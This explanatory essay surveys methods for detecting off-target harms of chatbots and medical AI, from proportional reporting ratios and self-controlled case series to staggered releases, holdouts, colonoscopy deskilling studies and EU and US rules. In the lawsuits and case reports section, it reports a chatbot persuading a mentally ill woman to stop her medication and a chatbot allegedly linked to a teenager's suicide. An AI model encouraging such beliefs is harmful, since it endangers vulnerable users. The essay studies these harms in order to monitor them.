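Drug regulators collect *spontaneous reports*, in which patients, doctors and companies describe something bad that happened after someone took a medicine. Nobody has to predict the event, because people report whatever worries them. A regulator could collect reports about chatbots and search them in the same way:

1. Staff code each report by product and type of event.
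2. They work out what share of a product's reports mention a particular event.
3. They divide that by the share for all other products.

The result is the *proportional reporting ratio*. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about one chatbot, of which 20 mention delusions, and 2,000 reports about other chatbots, of which 50 do:

**(20 ÷ 200) / (50 ÷ 2,000) = 10% / 2.5% = 4**

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 6.6. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* lists typical thresholds for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. This example meets all four, with a chi-squared of about 33.

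A *signal* is a reason to investigate. It isn't a rate, because the calculation divides by the number of reports, not the number of users. If this chatbot and its competitors each had 20 million users, there would be 1 report of delusions per million users for this chatbot and 2.5 per million for the others. The ratio would still be 4, because this chatbot's users rarely reported anything else.

The method assumes that people report other problems with each product in much the same way. Publicity can easily make this assumption false, and the FDA lists media attention and class-action lawsuits among the things that affect reporting. If news stories had prompted 10 of the 20 reports of delusions, the ratio without them would have been 2.1. A company could also hide the signal, perhaps by accident. If it added a button for minor complaints and received 800 more reports as a result, delusions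 would make up only 2% of its reports and the ratio would fall to 0.8.

The FDA warns that its database can't show how often an event happens, since many events go unreported and others appear twice. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes published studies that wrongly used reporting ratios from such data to infer causes or calculate how common a reaction was.

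Reports work best for rare, striking events that people readily connect with the product. They are much worse for detecting an increase in something common. A doctor in the 1980s whose heart patient died suddenly had little reason to blame the drug, so it took a trial, CAST, to show that the drug was causing deaths. Users who sleep slightly worse because of a chatbot probably won't report it either.

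### Lawsuits and case reports

Much of the public evidence about severe harm from chatbots comes from news stories, lawsuits and doctors' accounts of individual patients. Psychiatric Times (2025) reports that ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. It also describes a lawsuit against Character.AI in which a Florida mother blamed her teenage son's suicide on his relationship with a chatbot. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* searched for clinical reports up to March 2026 and found mostly cases like these.

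A single case can be very informative about how harm might happen, especially if the chat logs survive. But lawsuits contain one side's allegations, and journalists have little reason to write about users who were fine. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) reviewed such press reports in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* and concluded that only systematic research and formal safety monitoring can show whether the reported harms match real patterns of risk.

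Case reports lack a denominator and a comparison group. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million adult users, and 25 in every 100,000 adults develop psychosis each year. About 25,000 users would then develop psychosis in a year even if the chatbot were harmless, and some of them would have talked to it about their delusions. If the chatbot increased the risk by 4%, it would cause 1,000 extra cases, which would be very hard to pick out from the 25,000, however carefully doctors described each patient. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an expert panel thought that chatbots were probably harming people but that nobody could measure how much.

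The research literature has similar gaps. Diel and colleagues found 119 papers on how chatbots based on language models might harm mental health:

| Topic | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Argument, with no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tested chatbots on written cases |
| Overreliance on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Mixed, including 3 experiments |
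| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 looked for correlations at a single point in time |
| "AI psychosis" | 7 | 6 were conceptual and 1 tested chatbots' replies |

Diel and colleagues also list 22 types of harm, but these come only from the 32 papers of argument, so the number reflects what people worry about, not how many harms anyone has observed. The list is still useful for drawing up a portfolio because it includes possibilities that are easy to overlook, such as a chatbot undermining a patient's relationship with a therapist by giving conflicting advice.

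The review looked only for harms, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It didn't assess the quality of the papers, and its raters agreed only moderately on which to include. It also states that it found no randomised trials, although it describes one, in which Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the chatbot conditions they assigned.

### Loneliness and reverse causation

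Many surveys find that people who use chatbots for company are lonelier than people who don't. Chatbots may make people lonely, but lonely people may also turn to chatbots (*reverse causation*). Diel and colleagues cite a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression.

The same problem affects correlations between AI use and better outcomes. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, particularly if they had few human connections. The AI may have helped, but the survey took place only once, and less lonely people may have been more willing to try something new.

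Following the same people for longer helps establish what came first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn did this for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months.

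People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. Increased use also predicted greater isolation on a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, but it did not significantly predict a fall in a broader measure of social connection. A study with only one of these measures would have been either a warning about chatbots or fairly reassuring, depending on the measure. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

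Even a clear order of events doesn't prove a cause. A man whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in March and be lonelier in July because his wife has left. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups and other major events, which helps, but a questionnaire can't list everything that goes wrong in a year. In addition, 979 participants, fewer than half, completed all four surveys.

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users twice, a year apart, but it provides weaker evidence than that gap suggests about whether heavy use precedes lower wellbeing. How intensively people used chatbots at the first survey had no direct association with their wellbeing a year later. The reported association was indirect. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were using chatbots heavily at the second survey had lower wellbeing at that time. The researchers also measured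 time spent with other people only at the second survey. A bad few months could have produced the same results by leading people to talk to chatbots more, see friends less and feel worse.

The indirect association is also very small. Someone whose initial use was 1 SD above average ended up about 0.03 SD lower in wellbeing by this route. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants (37%) returned. Almost all the others had left the recruitment website, so many probably dropped out for reasons unrelated to chatbots. But heavier chatbot users and people with higher initial wellbeing were less likely to return. Each additional SD of use cut the odds of returning by about 37%, and each additional SD of initial wellbeing by about 27%.

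The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for what happened during the year to the people who dropped out. A heavy user might, for example, have made new friends and lost interest in surveys. Because the estimate is 0.03 SD, even a small amount of such dropout could create the whole association or hide a larger one.

### Comparing people with themselves

One way to avoid comparing lonely people with sociable people is to compare each person with themselves at another time. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* traces one such method, the *self-controlled case series*, to work on vaccines in 1995. Applied to a chatbot, it would go like this:

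1. Find users who had a particular event, such as an emergency psychiatric visit, within a set period.
2. Mark the days when each of them might have been at higher risk, such as days of heavy chatbot use.
3. Compare how often the event happened on those days and on the same people's other days.

Suppose 100 users each had one psychiatric emergency during a year. Each of them used the chatbot heavily on 60 days, and 30 of the emergencies happened on those days:

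**(30 ÷ 60) / (70 ÷ 305) = 2.2**

Emergencies were therefore about twice as frequent on days of heavy use. Genes, childhood and anything else that stayed constant during the year can't explain this, even if nobody measured them.

Things that changed during the year can bias the results. For example, a person who is becoming manic may sleep very little and talk to a chatbot all night, so the illness would cause the heavy use. The company could reduce this problem by studying the first 30 days after a change that users didn't choose, such as a new memory feature that it switched on for them.

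Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core Concepts* that the method suits sudden events with precise dates and effects that wear off. It would work badly for a friendship that fades over two years. It also gives only a relative risk. A ratio of 2.2 could mean one extra case per million users or one per hundred. To tell which, the company would need to know how many users had no emergency.

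*Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella* explains that the event must not affect later exposure or cut the observation short. Both conditions could fail with chatbots, because parents might delete the app after a crisis, and a suicide ends the observation. The simple version of the method therefore isn't suitable for studying suicide, the outcome that worries people most.

Researchers can sometimes spot the first problem in the data. In *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing*, hospital admissions were unusually rare in the 28 days before vaccination, probably because people who had just been in hospital postponed their vaccination. Counting those days as normal would have made the vaccines look more dangerous than they were, so the researchers analysed those days separately.

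### Outcomes the product can't affect

Another check is to repeat an analysis with an outcome that the product could not have changed. If the product still seems to affect this *negative control outcome*, something else must be distorting the comparison.

*Spotlight influenza* used this check on studies of flu vaccination among older people in Finland. Flu vaccines can't prevent much when little flu is circulating, so the researchers looked at hospital admissions for respiratory infections outside the flu season. A difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people then would suggest that the groups differed in health or habits. The researchers then adjusted for recorded characteristics and checked whether the difference disappeared.

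For a chatbot, a good negative control would be psychiatric emergencies in the year before people signed up. Suppose heavy users have 50% more emergencies than light users after signing up, but already had 40% more in the year before. Most of the gap can't be due to the chatbot. If that earlier difference stayed the same, dividing 1.5 by 1.4 would leave an increase of about 7%. But it might not stay the same, since people may download a companion app just as their lives are getting worse.

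The control outcome must also be subject to the same bias as the real one. Appendicitis would be a poor choice here, because lonely people probably don't get it much more often than anyone else. Researchers who found no difference in appendicitis would therefore learn nothing about loneliness. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to identify the likely source and direction of the bias before choosing a control.

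The Finnish researchers considered leftover bias unlikely when the confidence interval was consistent with no difference, but a wide interval doesn't rule out a large difference.

### Searching every diagnosis

Negative controls and self-controlled studies still require somebody to choose the harm. A *tree-based scan* searches all recorded diagnoses at once. It uses the way doctors classify diseases, in which a specific diagnosis belongs to a group of similar ones, and each group belongs to a larger group:

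1. Researchers estimate how many new diagnoses of each kind they would expect among a product's users if it had no effect.
2. They compare this with the actual number, for each diagnosis and each group.
3. They find the largest excess, allowing for chance variation.
4. They simulate thousands of datasets in which the product has no effect, and check how often chance produces an equally large excess anywhere.

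The fourth step does the same job as the corrections for multiple outcomes, so a search of a thousand diagnoses needn't produce a flood of false alarms. An invented example shows why it helps to search at several levels:

| New diagnoses among users | Expected | Actual | Excess ÷ typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis | 10,000 | 10,060 | 0.6 |
| Mental disorders | 1,200 | 1,260 | 1.7 |
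| Psychotic disorders | 40 | 70 | 4.7 |

The total number of diagnoses looks normal, but there is a clear excess of psychotic disorders. Chance would produce at least 70 cases only about once in 90,000 such comparisons. A scan can also detect an excess that is clear only in the total, as with clofibrate.

The scan depends on accurate expected numbers, which are hard to estimate if users differ from everyone else. Publicity could also bias the results. After enough articles about "AI psychosis", doctors may ask more patients about chatbots and diagnose psychosis more readily in those who use them. A scan also can't detect anything that doctors don't record. Doctors rarely diagnose loneliness or lost skills, so evaluators would still need surveys and tests.

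### Checking the results every week

A company that waited a year to run a scan would find some harms very late. But if it tested the accumulating data every week and flagged the product whenever a p-value fell below 0.05, it would wrongly flag a harmless product in about one year in three.

*Sequential testing* keeps this risk under control. In one simple version, researchers start with the number of emergencies they would expect from a harmless product. They then calculate how much better the data fit a 50% increase than no increase:

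**ratio = 1.5^(actual emergencies) × e^(−0.5 × expected emergencies)**

They raise the alarm if the ratio ever reaches 20. For a harmless product, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often they check. If they expected 20 emergencies and there have been 30, the ratio is about 9 and they keep watching. By the time they expected 40 and there have been 60, the ratio is about 76, so they would already have raised the alarm.

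The test's main weakness is that it relies on an estimate of the expected number of emergencies. If the normal rate is really 25% higher than the researchers assumed, a harmless product will eventually set off the alarm. The test is also unreliable for smaller harms. If a product increases emergencies by 20%, the data fit no increase and a 50% increase about equally well, so the alarm may come very late, and about one time in three it will never come. A second test tuned to smaller effects would eventually detect such a harm, but it would need much more data than the first test needs to detect a 50% increase.

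Reporting delays are another problem. Hospitals may take weeks to report an emergency, and the delay may differ between groups, as it did in CAST.

### Releasing updates in stages

None of these methods can easily estimate what would have happened without the product. A company can solve much of this problem when it releases an update, because it decides who gets the update first.

In a *staggered release*, the company gives the update to one group of users after another. If it chooses the order at random, the groups that have the update can be fairly compared with those still waiting. Companies often release software gradually anyway, to catch crashes, so randomising the order and recording more outcomes would take little extra effort. Hospitals can also randomise the order, which would have removed the main weakness of the Advance Alert Monitor study.

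The comparison ends once everybody has the update. A release that takes ten weeks can reveal a jump in emergency visits, but not a slow loss of friends. Updates may also overlap, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a change.

A *long-term holdout* solves the first problem by keeping a small random group on the old version for a year or more. This is the best way to detect harms that build up over many updates, such as the ten small losses of sleep in the guardrail example. A survey of about 175 people in the holdout and 175 other users would have an 80% chance of detecting the total loss of 0.3 SD.

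Detecting changes in rare events takes a much larger group. Suppose a company with 50 million users holds back 1% of them, or 500,000 people. At the American rate of about 180 emergency visits for self-harm per 100,000 people, the holdout would have about 900 visits a year, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 9%.

Companies have commercial reasons to dislike holdouts, since they must maintain an old product and deny some customers a better one. For ethical reasons, the holdout should immediately get any update that fixes a dangerous fault, so it can't be used to measure the effect of that fix. People may also leave a product that feels out of date, so researchers must keep following everyone they originally assigned, including those who have closed their accounts.

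Holdouts can't measure the effect of having a chatbot compared with having none, because everyone in them still has the old version. If the new version changes how users treat their friends and relatives, it will also affect the holdout, because some of those people are in it. This will make the difference between the two groups look too small.

### What happens when doctors lose the AI

Some off-target effects appear only when the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish endoscopy centres where doctors had begun using AI in some colonoscopies to highlight possible polyps, or growths, on the camera image of the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

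Zhou's 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the fall 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the counts as 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after. If AI caused the fall, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found.

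One plausible mechanism is that doctors get used to waiting for AI to mark polyps and then search less thoroughly without it. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps.

The study is weak evidence of this, though. Nobody randomised the order, and winter patients may differ from autumn ones. More of the patients in the second period were men, which should have raised detection slightly, but other differences may have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded. Zhou points out that they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could matter a great deal, and that it isn't clear why some patients had a colonoscopy without AI once it was available. The study also involved only 19 doctors.

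If the effect is real, other trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because using it may have made the doctors worse at working without it in the control group. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 points. If the same doctors would have found adenomas in 40% of patients had they never used AI, the true gain over a hospital without AI would be only 4.7 points. Nobody knows how often control groups got worse in this way. Researchers could find out by comparing the control patients with patients of doctors who had never used the software.

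*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested for loss of skill more directly. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
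|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors were clearly better or worse than before they used it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That excludes a fall as large as the adjusted Polish estimate of 31%, but it doesn't exclude a smaller one.

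The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may wear off. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which doctors might most easily miss. Neither study was randomised, and the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

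For patients, the important outcome is how many people get bowel cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI to detect polyps reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Many of the polyps AI finds are tiny, and its use also leads doctors to remove more harmless ones.

The company that makes the software could not have found doctors' loss of skill in its own logs, because the software wasn't running during unassisted colonoscopies. Hospitals would have to keep recording how well doctors do without it. They could also introduce the software one hospital at a time, in random order, and compare unassisted colonoscopies at hospitals that have it with those at hospitals still waiting.

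### Health records and consent

AI companies know who used their products and when, but they rarely know who went to hospital. Most of these methods therefore need data from both sides:

| Method | Data from the company | Data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports | Complaints, product version, number of users | Reports from doctors and relatives |
| Self-controlled case series | Dates of use and updates for people who had the event | Dates of the events |
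| Negative control outcomes | Amount of use and sign-up dates | Health records from before sign-up |
| Tree-based scan | Who used the product, and which version | All new diagnoses, for users and a comparison group |
| Sequential testing | Number of active users each week | Dated events, with little delay |
| Staggered release | The random order and the date each user got the update | Health records or surveys |
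| Long-term holdout | Each user's assigned group, even after they leave | Health records or surveys |

Research is much easier when records are nearly complete, as in Norway's colonoscopy registry. The registry includes patients without asking for their consent, but informs them in writing and lets them opt out. It identifies them by an anonymous number, and the country's data protection authority licenses it. By contrast, fewer than half the patients in the study by Pedersen and colleagues returned a questionnaire about their colonoscopy, so the researchers left pain out of their main analysis.

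An opt-out system is harder to justify for chatbots. People expect a hospital to keep a record of their colonoscopy, but they don't expect anyone to link what they tell a chatbot about an affair or a drinking problem to their medical file. Diel and colleagues reviewed 32 argumentative papers and found that data security was the most common concern, raised in 13 of them. They add that general-purpose chatbots often lack the legal protection that American medical records have.

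Monitoring could also cause off-target harms itself. If people think a chatbot is connected to their health records, some may stop telling it about suicidal thoughts or avoid seeing a doctor.

Most of the methods don't need the content of any conversation. A self-controlled study needs dates of use, and a holdout needs only a record of which group each person was in. An independent body, such as a national statistics office, could match this data to hospital records, remove the names and publish totals. The company and the hospital would never see each other's records. Totals for small groups would still need care, because a table showing one psychotic episode in one village might identify the patient.

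Asking for consent first is fairer, but only some people will agree, and they may be healthier or more trusting than the rest. If a company asks for permission and then randomly chooses which volunteers get an update, the comparison is still sound, though the result applies only to people like them. Consent is a much bigger problem for a scan or a survey of users, where the volunteers may differ from the comparison group in ways nobody has recorded.

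A company could sensibly start by asking users for consent and linking records only within randomised releases and holdouts. If 10% of 50 million users agreed, the company could randomise 5 million people, which is enough to study self-harm but not suicide. Linking everyone's records without consent would need a much stronger case, such as a serious signal of harm that researchers can't test in any other way.

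### What the law requires

Few laws require this kind of monitoring. The closest is the EU's AI Act, where Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform for as long as they are in use. High-risk systems include AI that assesses students' learning or decides which emergency patients to treat first, but generally not companion chatbots. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

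A different part of the Act already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their providers have had to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, but only if the AI directly or indirectly led to them. These are cause-specific outcomes, so somebody must suspect the AI before reporting one. A slight rise in psychosis among millions of users might never produce a reportable incident.

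The EU's Digital Services Act covers a broader range of harms. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year, including serious negative effects on physical and mental wellbeing. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request internal data to study these risks. That could include A/B test results, which would be very useful, but platforms don't hold hospital records and the law doesn't require them to run holdouts. These duties apply to a stand-alone chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

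In the United States, makers of medical devices, including software that qualifies as one, must generally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA can also order makers of some higher-risk devices to study them after release. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the agency has been merging its databases of harmful events, that device reports are due to be added in May 2026, and that the agency plans to publish data daily. These changes should help researchers find signs of harm sooner, but the reports still won't show how many people used each device, so researchers won't be able to calculate rates of harm from them alone.

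The device rules generally don't cover a chatbot that offers company or general wellbeing advice without claiming to treat an illness. They are also poorly suited to detecting gradual harms from products they do cover. If using AI made doctors worse at finding polyps without it, each missed polyp would look like an ordinary human mistake, and nobody would have a reason to report the software.
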